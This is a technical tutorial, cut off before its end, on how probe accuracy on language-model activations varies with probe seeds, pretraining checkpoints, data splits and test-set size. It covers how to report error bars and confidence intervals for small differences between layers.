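# How much probe accuracy varies with random seeds, pretraining runs and data splits, and how to test small differences

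## What a probe score measures and where its randomness enters

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether the network represents some property of its input. The network learned another task first, such as filling in missing words, and its weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe can tell from the activations alone whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes tense in an easily accessible form. Researchers began probing language representations around 2015, starting with word embeddings, and soon extended the method to whole sentences, translation systems and image models.

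Conclusions from probing often depend on small differences in accuracy. For example, a paper might report that a property peaks at layer 8 of a network because a probe there scores 85.4%, while a probe on layer 7 scores 84.9%. Repeating the study with another random seed, another data split or a newly trained copy of the network will change the scores somewhat, and a gap of half a point is small enough that layer 7 may then score higher. The size of the change depends on which of these the researcher varies.

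### From a sentence to a score

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method formally. Given an input *x*, layer *l* of the network *f* produces activations *f_l(x)*, a list of numbers. The probe *g* predicts the property *z* from *f_l(x)*. The probe's measured performance depends on the probe itself, the network, the data that trained the network, and the labelled data that trained and tested the probe.

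Suppose a researcher wants to probe for tense in BERT-Base, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT-Base has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every word or word piece. The researcher collects sentences whose tense is known and divides them into training, validation and test sets. She runs every sentence through the network and stores one vector per sentence from the chosen layer, for instance the average over its words. She then uses the training set to fit the probe, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of the 768 numbers into a probability, and the validation set to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. The probe's score is the share of test sentences it classifies correctly.

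Doing this for every layer and plotting accuracy against depth gives the layer-wise curve, which for BERT-Base has 12 points. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a probing configuration as a task, an encoder (including the choice of layer) and a classifier. Two points on a layer-wise curve are therefore configurations that differ only in the encoder.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple probe trained to predict whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using activations from an untrained BERT with random weights. The probe reached non-trivial accuracy. Random activations still depend on the input words, and a classifier can exploit that. Running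 more seeds would not support the claim that such a network has learned about sentiment. The paper therefore separates estimation error, which covers variation across seeds, datasets and settings as well as missing corrections for multiple tests, from a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. Confidence intervals and significance tests address only estimation error.

### Where chance enters

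Suppose the probe on layer 8 scores 85.0%. Chance first affected that score when Google pretrained BERT. The pretraining seed determined the random initial weights and the order of the training text, so another seed would have produced a different checkpoint (saved set of weights), with a different layer 8.

The labelled data are another source of randomness. The researcher's sentences are a sample from a much larger population, and a random split decides which of them the probe learns from. Training on different sentences gives a different probe, sometimes a very different one. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, notes that adding or deleting a few training points can change some classifiers a great deal.

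Training the probe adds randomness through the probe seed, which sets the probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. A regularised logistic regression trained to its single optimum reaches the same solution whatever the seed, but a probe with hidden layers can reach many different ones.

Even after a probe is trained, its score depends on which sentences are drawn for the test set, because that set is finite. If the probe's true accuracy over all possible sentences is *p*, its score on *n* randomly drawn sentences has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the binomial formula. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring layers. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that this formula agreed reasonably well with the variation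 they saw when they resampled the data of three classification tasks.

A new random split changes both the training set and the test set, so it mixes two of these sources. Dietterich treats them separately and adds wrong labels as a further source. If annotators mislabelled 3% of the test items at random, no classifier can get its error below 3%. In probing, label errors mostly lower the highest accuracy that any layer can reach, and any randomness they add is part of the variation from the choice of test items.

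### The score as a sum

For a given layer, write the accuracy from one run as

$$A_{mdpt} = \mu + M_m + D_d + P_p + T_t + I_{mdpt}$$

The subscripts identify the checkpoint (*m*), the training and validation data (*d*), the probe seed (*p*) and the test set (*t*) that the run used.

- μ is the true mean, the accuracy averaged over all the checkpoints, data draws, probe seeds and test sets that could have come up under the same recipe.
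- *M_m* is how far checkpoint *m* lies above or below μ, averaged over everything else.
- *D_d* is the same for the training and validation data, and *P_p* for the probe seed.
- *T_t* is positive when the test items happen to be easy and negative when they happen to be hard.
- *I_mdpt* collects the interactions: effects of a particular combination that the separate terms miss. It contains a term for each pair, such as (*MT*)_*mt* for a checkpoint that happens to suit these test items, and smaller terms for combinations of three or four.

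Every term except μ averages to zero. The equation holds by construction, since the last term takes up whatever the others leave over. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use a decomposition of the same form for benchmark scores and call it tautological. Its use lies in the next step. When the draws are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

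$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_I^2$$

Each σ² is the variance of the term with the same letter. (Training and test parts that come out of one small pool are not quite independent, and the formula is then an approximation.)

The interactions can be larger than the main terms. The clearest case comes from image classification, where Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their random seed and split the test set into two halves. Accuracy over the whole test set differed by 1.4 points between the best and worst runs, but the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Nearly all of the seeds' apparent effect was therefore an interaction between seed and test items, which a larger test set would have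 shrunk. After much shorter training, runs that did better on one half also tended to do better on the other, so some seeds really were better. Although Jordan studied full networks, the spread in probe accuracy across seeds on one fixed test set may likewise overstate how much the probes differ in quality.

A probe seed that gives high accuracy on one checkpoint has no particular reason to do so on every other, so an analyst can also fold *P_p* into the interactions and treat probe seeds as fresh repetitions within each combination of checkpoint and data. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on how far ratings by language models generalise, treats repeated runs of a model this way.

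Bouthillier and colleagues caution that the contributions they measured are not independent and do not add up to the total. This is consistent with the formula, because they varied one source at a time and held the others fixed. With two sources *a* and *b*, varying *a* alone gives on average σ_a² + σ_ab², where σ_ab² is the variance of the interaction, and varying *b* alone gives σ_b² + σ_ab². Their sum therefore counts the interaction twice.

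Averaging over *n_M* checkpoints reduces σ_M² to σ_M²/*n_M*, and averaging over *n_P* probe seeds reduces σ_P² to σ_P²/*n_P*. If the researcher runs every combination, the variance of their interaction is divided by the product of the two numbers. The test-set variance is divided by the number of test items. No amount of one kind of repetition makes up for the absence of another. A study of a single checkpoint keeps all of σ_M², whether it has a thousand test sentences or a million. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated this situation for evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. Intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and grader covered the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

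### Fitted probe, checkpoint and training procedure

Which of the terms count as noise depends on the claim. In Dietterich's example, a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one finished classifier and needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships a learning algorithm that will train again on each customer's mail, so it needs to know how well the algorithm does on new training data. Probing adds another source of randomness, because the probed network is also the product of a random training run.

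| Question | What stays fixed | What the error bar must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is this fitted probe more accurate than that one? | Checkpoint, training data, probe seed | Test items |
| Does layer 8 of this checkpoint carry tense more accessibly than layer 7? | Checkpoint | Training data, probe seed, test items |
| Does the training procedure reliably produce networks with this pattern? | Architecture, training text and settings | Pretraining seed, training data, probe seed, test items |

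An engineer who wants to install a probe as a monitor on a running system needs to know how accurate that particular fitted probe is. *M*, *D* and *P* are then fixed, and a large enough test set is sufficient to estimate the probe's accuracy. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that an error bar computed from the test set indicates how far one fitted model's future performance might stray from the estimate, but not whether the method would work as well if training ran again.

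The claim that layer 8 carries tense is about the layer, not one particular set of 769 probe weights, so testing it requires training the probe several times on different data. The checkpoint can stay the same. Someone who studies a network because many people use it doesn't need results from other pretraining runs and can reasonably treat *M_m* as part of the answer, though the conclusion is then narrower. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, agreement between repeated runs of one model under one prompt generalises only to that model and that prompt. Similarly, five probe seeds on one checkpoint support a conclusion only about that checkpoint.

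The sentence "BERT represents tense best in layer 8" sounds like a statement about BERT in general, meaning the architecture and the way of training it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, a single checkpoint, from the procedure that produced it and could have produced many others. To make statements about the procedure possible, they pretrained 25 copies of BERT-Base that differ only in starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their summary of the procedure is the plain average of the measured performance over the *n_s* pretraining seeds *S_1*, *S_2* and so on:

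$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat L(S_j)$$

Here *L̂*(*S_j*) is the test-set performance of the network from seed *S_j*, and *θ̂* estimates the average over all possible seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, which largely explains why most published results use only a few released checkpoints.

### Reading a "plus or minus"

Suppose a researcher trains the layer-8 probe with five probe seeds on one checkpoint and one split with 1,000 test sentences, and gets accuracies of 84.4, 84.7, 85.0, 85.3 and 85.6%, with a mean of 85.0%.

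The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The squared distances from 85.0 add up to 0.90. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives 0.225, and the square root of that is 0.47 points. More runs would make this estimate more precise but not systematically smaller.

The standard error describes how much the mean would typically vary if the researcher repeated all five runs with new seeds. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.47/√5 = 0.21 points, so it shrinks with more runs.

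A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a normally distributed estimate, it extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, because 2.5% of a standard normal distribution lies beyond 1.96 in each tail (Gundersen, 2021, *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals*). That would give plus or minus 0.42. But a standard deviation estimated from only five runs is itself uncertain, so Student's *t* distribution replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to plus or minus 0.59.

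All of these figures describe variation across probe seeds. For the run that scored 85.0%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points from the 1,000 test sentences, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.2 points. The same experiment could therefore be correctly reported as "85.0 ± 0.2", "85.0 ± 0.5", "85.0 ± 0.6", "85.0 ± 1.1" or "85.0 ± 2.2", depending on what the ± denotes. The researcher cannot estimate variation across pretraining seeds from one checkpoint.

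An error bar computed over the wrong source of randomness can hide the uncertainty completely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test never changes these scores, so an error bar over repetitions has length zero. Yet the number correct has a standard deviation of 5 over different sets of 100 such questions, so a lead of 2 could easily arise by chance. Similarly, a logistic-regression probe that always reaches the same optimum has the same accuracy for every probe seed, but that accuracy is still uncertain by a point or more.

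NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its 2026 paper checklist to state which factors of variability their error bars capture, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For the invented study above, a caption that meets this request would give the mean over five probe seeds with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.6 points, and add that the study used one checkpoint, one split and 1,000 test sentences.

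## Retraining the probe from different seeds

Retraining the probe with a new seed takes the least compute of any repetition in a probing study, because the researcher already has the activations and only has to train a small classifier. Some probes reach exactly the same accuracy every time, but for others a new seed can change how the layers rank by accuracy.

### One optimum or many

L2-regularised logistic regression looks for the weights *w* and intercept *b* that minimise

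$$J(w,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *x_i* is the activation vector of training example *i*, *y_i* is its label (+1 or −1), and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This function is strictly convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two points is lower than the average of its values at those points. If two different sets of weights both reached the minimum, the function's value halfway between them would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The function therefore has a single optimum, and a solver that runs to convergence finds it from any starting weights. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) use this uniqueness in their analysis of such classifiers in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Another common linear probe, the difference of means, requires no training. The researcher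 subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.

The argument fails without the penalty. BERT-Base gives 768 numbers per sentence, so with 500 training sentences some set of weights will almost always separate the classes perfectly. Scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further, so training has no optimum to converge to. Plain gradient descent also changes the weights only along combinations of the training activations. These span at most 500 of the 768 dimensions, so the random starting weights stay unchanged in at least 268 dimensions and still affect predictions for new sentences. Stopping training early also leaves the probe partly dependent on its starting weights, even with a penalty.

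A probe with hidden layers has many optima, however long it trains. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Averaging the weights from before and after the swap usually gives a probe that predicts badly, so the loss is not convex. Some other optima give different predictions, which is why accuracy varies with the seed.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, probed a multilingual BERT for syntax trees in five languages, using three probe seeds and a probe with one convex and one non-convex part. The convex part is a linear classifier that predicts the relation between a word and its head, such as "subject". The other part projects the activations into a space where distances between words should match their distances in the tree. Its loss is not convex, because reversing the sign of every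 weight in the projection leaves all distances unchanged. Across seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.00 to 0.13 points for labeling relations and 0.02 to 0.31 points for attaching words to the right head. Attachment accuracy varied more than label accuracy in all five languages. Label accuracy still varied slightly, presumably because training stopped a little short of the optimum.

Repeating a run with the same seed tests only whether the software gives the same results again. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that rerunning all 864 probes on stored activations reproduced all 7,776 accuracies exactly, but the study did not measure how much they would change with a different seed.

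### Layers 1 and 2 of ELMo

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that changing only the probe seed can reverse which of two layers has the higher accuracy. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers above it that take context into account. The task was part-of-speech tagging, or giving each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they stopped training it when its loss on the development data no longer improved. They trained it on about 950,000 words and tested it on 56,684.

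They trained the probe with five seeds. With seed 1, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With seed 0, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Layer 1 was therefore ahead by about 96 test words with seed 1 and behind by about 57 with seed 0. Someone who ran only one seed could have ranked either layer first, depending on the seed. Whether either lead is statistically significant is a separate question.

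The remedy that Voita and Titov proposed was to replace accuracy with description length. Suppose that Alice knows the activations and the tags, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a tag to which it gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a tag with probability 1/8 costs three bits. Bob has no trained probe to begin with, however, so the code must also cover the cost of getting one. The online code does this by sending the tags in blocks:

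1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training method and its seed. Alice sends the tags of the first 0.1% of the words, about 950, at a flat rate of log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits each.
2. Both train the same probe on those 950 words, and Alice uses it to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
3. They train again on everything sent so far, and repeat this at 0.4%, 0.8% and so on. The last probe trains on half the data and encodes the other half.

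The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{k=2}^{11}\,\sum_{j\in B_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(j)}$$

where *n_1* is the number of words in the first block, *K* is the number of tags, *B_k* is the set of words in block *k* (there are 11 blocks), and *q_{k−1}*(*j*) is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the correct tag of word *j*.

Layer 1 had a description length of 96 kilobits and layer 2 had one of 115, a difference of 20%, although their accuracies were 97.5% and 97.3%. The two lengths differed clearly for all five seeds. Accuracy measures only whether the top-ranked tag is correct after training on all the data, when both layers are close to their ceiling. Description length also depends on how much probability the correct tag received. It is related to the area under the learning curve, so it favours a layer from which a probe can learn the tags with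 few examples. Adding up the results of ten probes over most of the 950,000 words should also average out some of the chance variation between training runs.

A second code, the variational code, gave the same order. It treats the probe's weights as random variables and counts the bits needed to send them at the precision they need, so a simple probe takes fewer bits. The total code length was 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 kilobits for layer 2.

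This is narrow evidence for a general remedy. The experiment used one network, five seeds and one linguistic task, plus a control version of that task with random tags. On other tasks in the same paper, the two codes can rank the layers differently. For named entities, the variational code is shorter for layer 1 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The same happens when the probe classifies relations between nouns. Description length also measures something slightly different from accuracy. A layer can have the shorter code because its tags are easier to learn from little data, even if a fully trained probe is just as accurate on the other layer.

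Accuracy was also more consistent than the two seeds suggest. Voita and Titov tried ten probe architectures, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy in all ten, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the architecture in which changing the seed reversed the order of the layers had the smallest gap. Averaging accuracy over several architectures would therefore have ranked the layers in the same order as the codes did.

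### Spread in recent probes

Many newer probes are much larger than a logistic regression. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 25 million parameters. It finds the individual claims in a language model's answer and estimates how often other answers sampled from the same model would contradict each one. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here an unreliable claim) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For each of five language models, they trained the probe with five seeds and tested every run on the same claims.

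| Language model | AUROC, seed 42 | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.014 |

The paper's main results come from seed 42, which is above the five-seed mean for every model. If seed 42 were an ordinary draw, the chance of this would be about 3%, the same as getting five heads in a row. Tuning may explain it, because the team chose each model's settings from 24 to 28 configurations. If those trial runs used seed 42, the winning configuration probably scored well partly because it happened to suit that seed.

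The spread is small compared with the probe's lead over other methods, but it matters for finer comparisons. Qwen3-4B ranks first with seed 42 but third when results are averaged over seeds. On Qwen3-14B, the last component added to the probe raised AUROC from 0.933 to 0.939, a gain of less than one standard deviation across seeds.

Seeds can matter more when the test data differ from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) includes a five-seed check of SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts from activations whether an answer is correct. The score was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probe ranks answers perfectly by risk and 0 if the ranking is random. When the probe was tested on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset. Averaging over three datasets reduced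 it to 0.05, close to the 0.06 (0.10/√3) expected if the seed affected each dataset independently.

Some published "seed" spreads include variation from sources other than the probe seed. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one number sets both the data split and the probe's starting weights. In *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), each repetition also draws new training examples.

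### What three seeds can support

Three seeds are a common choice. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean accuracy is the sample mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation of their accuracies, and *t* is the critical value from Student's *t* distribution. For three seeds, the margin is 4.30 × *s*/√3, or about 2.5*s*.

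| Probe seeds | *t* | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98*s* |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48*s* |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24*s* |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72*s* |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47*s* |

When the standard deviation across seeds is 0.2 points, three seeds give a layer's mean accuracy to within 0.5 points, and ten seeds to within 0.14. Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, which is worth two more runs of a small classifier.

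The interval is so wide at three seeds mainly because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Under the same assumption of normality, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half of *s* to more than six times *s*. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, a probe on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B scored 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5% with three seeds. The mean is 56.9%, *s* is 7.9 points, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 37% to 77%.

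The paper gives the standard deviation of those scores as 6.4 because it divides the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of two. That describes the spread of these particular runs, but it is too small to use for a confidence interval and would shrink this one to plus or minus 16 points. On another model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, all three seeds scored exactly 62.5%, so the confidence interval would have zero width, an implausible result.

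The *t*-interval is also unreliable for a probe that usually trains well but occasionally fails. If one seed in five fails, a sample of three seeds will include no failures 51% of the time, a sample of five 33% and a sample of ten 11%.

### The best seed or all of them

Some researchers train with many seeds and report the best result. Bethard (2022) defends this in *We need to talk about random seeds*, arguing that the seed is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, so choosing it on validation data is "safe". He also considers it safe to combine models from several seeds in an ensemble, or to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. He calls two other uses "risky". One is running a single fixed seed, which probably understates how well the method can perform and doesn't guarantee replication, since some software has given different results from the same seed. The other is comparing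 two methods by varying only the seed, because the resulting scores cover only a small and biased sample of the models each method could produce. Of the 85 language-processing articles he examined, 48 used seeds in one of these risky ways, 24 for each.

Choosing the best seed makes sense for a probe that will be used as a monitor, since only the chosen probe will run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains probes from 100 seeds and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. A different set of 100 seeds would have produced a different best probe, and the paper treats this as the main uncertainty in the probe's test result. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the 100 runs with replacement, captures this uncertainty poorly because it keeps selecting the same probe. The paper therefore uses a smoothed bootstrap, which slightly varies the validation and test scores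 of each resampled run. The same chart also shows language models, which ran only once each. Their error bars reflect the finite test set instead, so they are not directly comparable with the probes' error bars.

The best seed's score is a poor summary for a claim about layers. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. If two layers have the same mean accuracy but standard deviations across seeds of 0.1 and 0.3 points, picking the highest of five test scores for each puts the more variable layer ahead by 0.23 points on average. Choosing the seed on validation data gives an unbiased test score for the chosen probe, but the comparison is still between lucky probes instead of typical ones. It also shrinks the more variable layer's advantage to the extent that validation results fail to predict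 test results. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, validation results hardly predicted test results at all.

The mean over all seeds, shown with its spread, suits a layer-wise curve better. Bethard's objection to varying only the seed still partly applies, because this mean describes only one probe setup. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that variation across settings is more informative than variation across seeds, though they report both. Repeating the comparison with several probe sizes and penalties, as Voita and Titov did with ten architectures, partly answers the objection.

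Another option is an ensemble, which averages the scores of probes trained with different seeds. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this with three seeds, using a probe that learns which words of a text to weight most heavily. Averaging reduces the seed's influence, but the result is the accuracy of the ensemble, and a single probe would usually do somewhat worse.

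### Equal accuracy, different directions

Two linear probes can have the same accuracy but point in different directions. This matters when researchers use the weight vector itself, for instance by adding it to a network's activations to change the network's behaviour (steering). The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees, across pairs of ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 examples from one source. Because the training examples also varied, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

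A low cosine can exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose the activations have just two dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.01. A probe with weights (1, 2) and a probe with weights (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, yet they classify almost every input alike, because the second dimension barely varies. Real activations behave similarly: in the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. The paper therefore weights the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

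$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

In the two-dimensional example this gives 0.999. On the paper's probes, which were trained on different kinds of true and false statements, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much concept activation vectors vary with the random examples used to fit them. These vectors are the weight vectors of linear probes that separate examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from randomly chosen examples. Each new random sample gives a somewhat different vector, even though the regularised fit has a single optimum for any given sample. They proved that, when the concept examples stay fixed, the total variance of the vector falls in proportion to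 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. They found the same trend in experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-and-text models. The choice of starting weights and optimiser mainly changed the size of the variance, which still fell in proportion to 1/*N*.

The TCAV score can remain unstable even after the concept vector has stabilised. The score is the share of a class's inputs for which moving the activations along the vector makes that class more likely. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, its variance levelled off as *N* grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, for which a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of the effect. For a fixed total number of random examples, they therefore recommend using one large sample and the difference of means to get a stable vector, and averaging many smaller runs to get a stable TCAV score.

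High accuracy does not guarantee a good direction for steering either. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, but the difference of means steered the model better on both. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim, the results were reversed.

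## Changing the data split and the size of the test set

A regularised logistic regression reaches the same accuracy with every probe seed, but a new random split still changes its accuracy because both the training and test sentences differ.

A researcher can measure the effects of the training sample and the test sample separately. For the training sample, she trains the probe on several training sets and compares the scores on one fixed test set. The effect of the test sample needs no retraining, because she can estimate it from the right and wrong answers of a single trained probe. Suppose the scores from ten training sets have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the 1,000 test sentences give a standard error of 1.1 points. Drawing both samples afresh would then give a standard deviation of about √(0.6² + 1.1²) = 1.25 points. This is slightly too high, because it counts the interaction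 between the two samples twice. Quadrupling the test set would reduce the total to 0.8 points, while using more training sets, however many, would not reduce the 1.1 points.

### The amount of training data

SentEval, a widely used toolkit for testing sentence representations, provides 100,000 training sentences for each probing task. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, examined whether results depend on that number. They scored seven sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, on nine English probing tasks. The training sets ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, and the test sets always had 10,000. For each pair of training sizes, they calculated the correlation between the encoders' scores at the two sizes.

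With logistic regression, the correlation averaged 0.81 over all pairs of training-set sizes, and the lowest for any pair was 0.50. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every number in the vector as separate evidence, the average was 0.67 and the lowest was 0.29. Results from training sets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples agreed best with those from the other sizes, while results from 2,000 and 100,000 (the SentEval default) agreed worst. Eger and colleagues therefore favour logistic regression with about 10,000 examples.

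This pattern is partly due to the measure, because the smallest and largest sizes lie at the ends of the range and so are further from the other sizes on average than 10,000 is. Eger and colleagues also point out that agreement does not guarantee correctness. The correlations reflect both a systematic effect and a random one. More data may help some encoders more than others, which would happen again in a repetition, but any particular 2,000 sentences will also favour some encoders by chance. Only repeated draws of the same size can separate the two effects. Neighbouring layers of one network usually differ much less than these seven encoders, so the ranking of layers is probably even more sensitive to the training sample.

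### The sampling error of a finite test set

The standard error of a probe's score on *n* test items is given by the binomial formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the probe's true accuracy. Each item is scored 1 or 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent items divides that variance by *n*. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 items (√(0.95 × 0.05/1,000)) and 3.4 points for 40.

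| Independent test items | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 85% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The usual interval, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when the test set is small and the accuracy is high. For a probe that gets 38 of 40 items right, it runs from 88% to 102%. A probe that gets every item right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy *p* for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of the observed accuracy. For 38 correct out of 40 it runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, and for 16 out of 16 from 81% to 100%.

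*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* followed probe accuracy through the pretraining of a language model. Part of the study used 16 test examples per moral category. After 1,000 training steps, the probe for authority and subversion scored 100% and the probe for care and harm scored 87.5%. This gap amounts to two examples, so the study treats it as sampling noise and draws no conclusion about which category the model learned first.

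The syntax study *Encoded but Not Decoded* has 48 test items, so every score is a multiple of 1/48, or 2.1 points. The probe uses the activations to predict who leaves in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John leaves, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary does. For each item, the prediction comes from a probe trained on the other 47. The table compares the standard deviation across the study's three probe seeds, again dividing by two instead of three, with the binomial standard error.

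| Language model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across probe seeds | Standard error from 48 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.4% | 2.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 84.7% | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 98.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.6% | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 62.5% | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.9% | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 66.0% | 6.4 | 6.8 |

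The sampling error is larger for six of the seven models. It is 7 points for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, even though all three seeds gave the same score.

This matters for the study's claims about small differences, such as the claim that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) harms Qwen3-0.6B's answers more than it harms the information in its activations. The model's own accuracy fell by 14.1% of its original value, and the probe's by 11.2%. But the probe only went from 45 correct items to 40, and two more errors would have reversed the comparison. The study's main finding, that probes recover the right answer more often than the models give it, is based on much larger gaps for most of the models.

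### Items that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that the probe's success on one item is independent of its success on the others. Words from the same sentence often break this assumption. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, compared part-of-speech taggers on newspaper text. In the headline "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", the tagger LAPOS mislabelled five of the seven words, apparently because their capital letters made them look like proper nouns. Another tagger, Flair, got all seven right. Because LAPOS's five errors seem to share a cause, they give less information about its accuracy than five errors in unrelated sentences would.

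If every group has *m* items, and the correlation between the results on two items of a group is *r*, the variance of the accuracy changes by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

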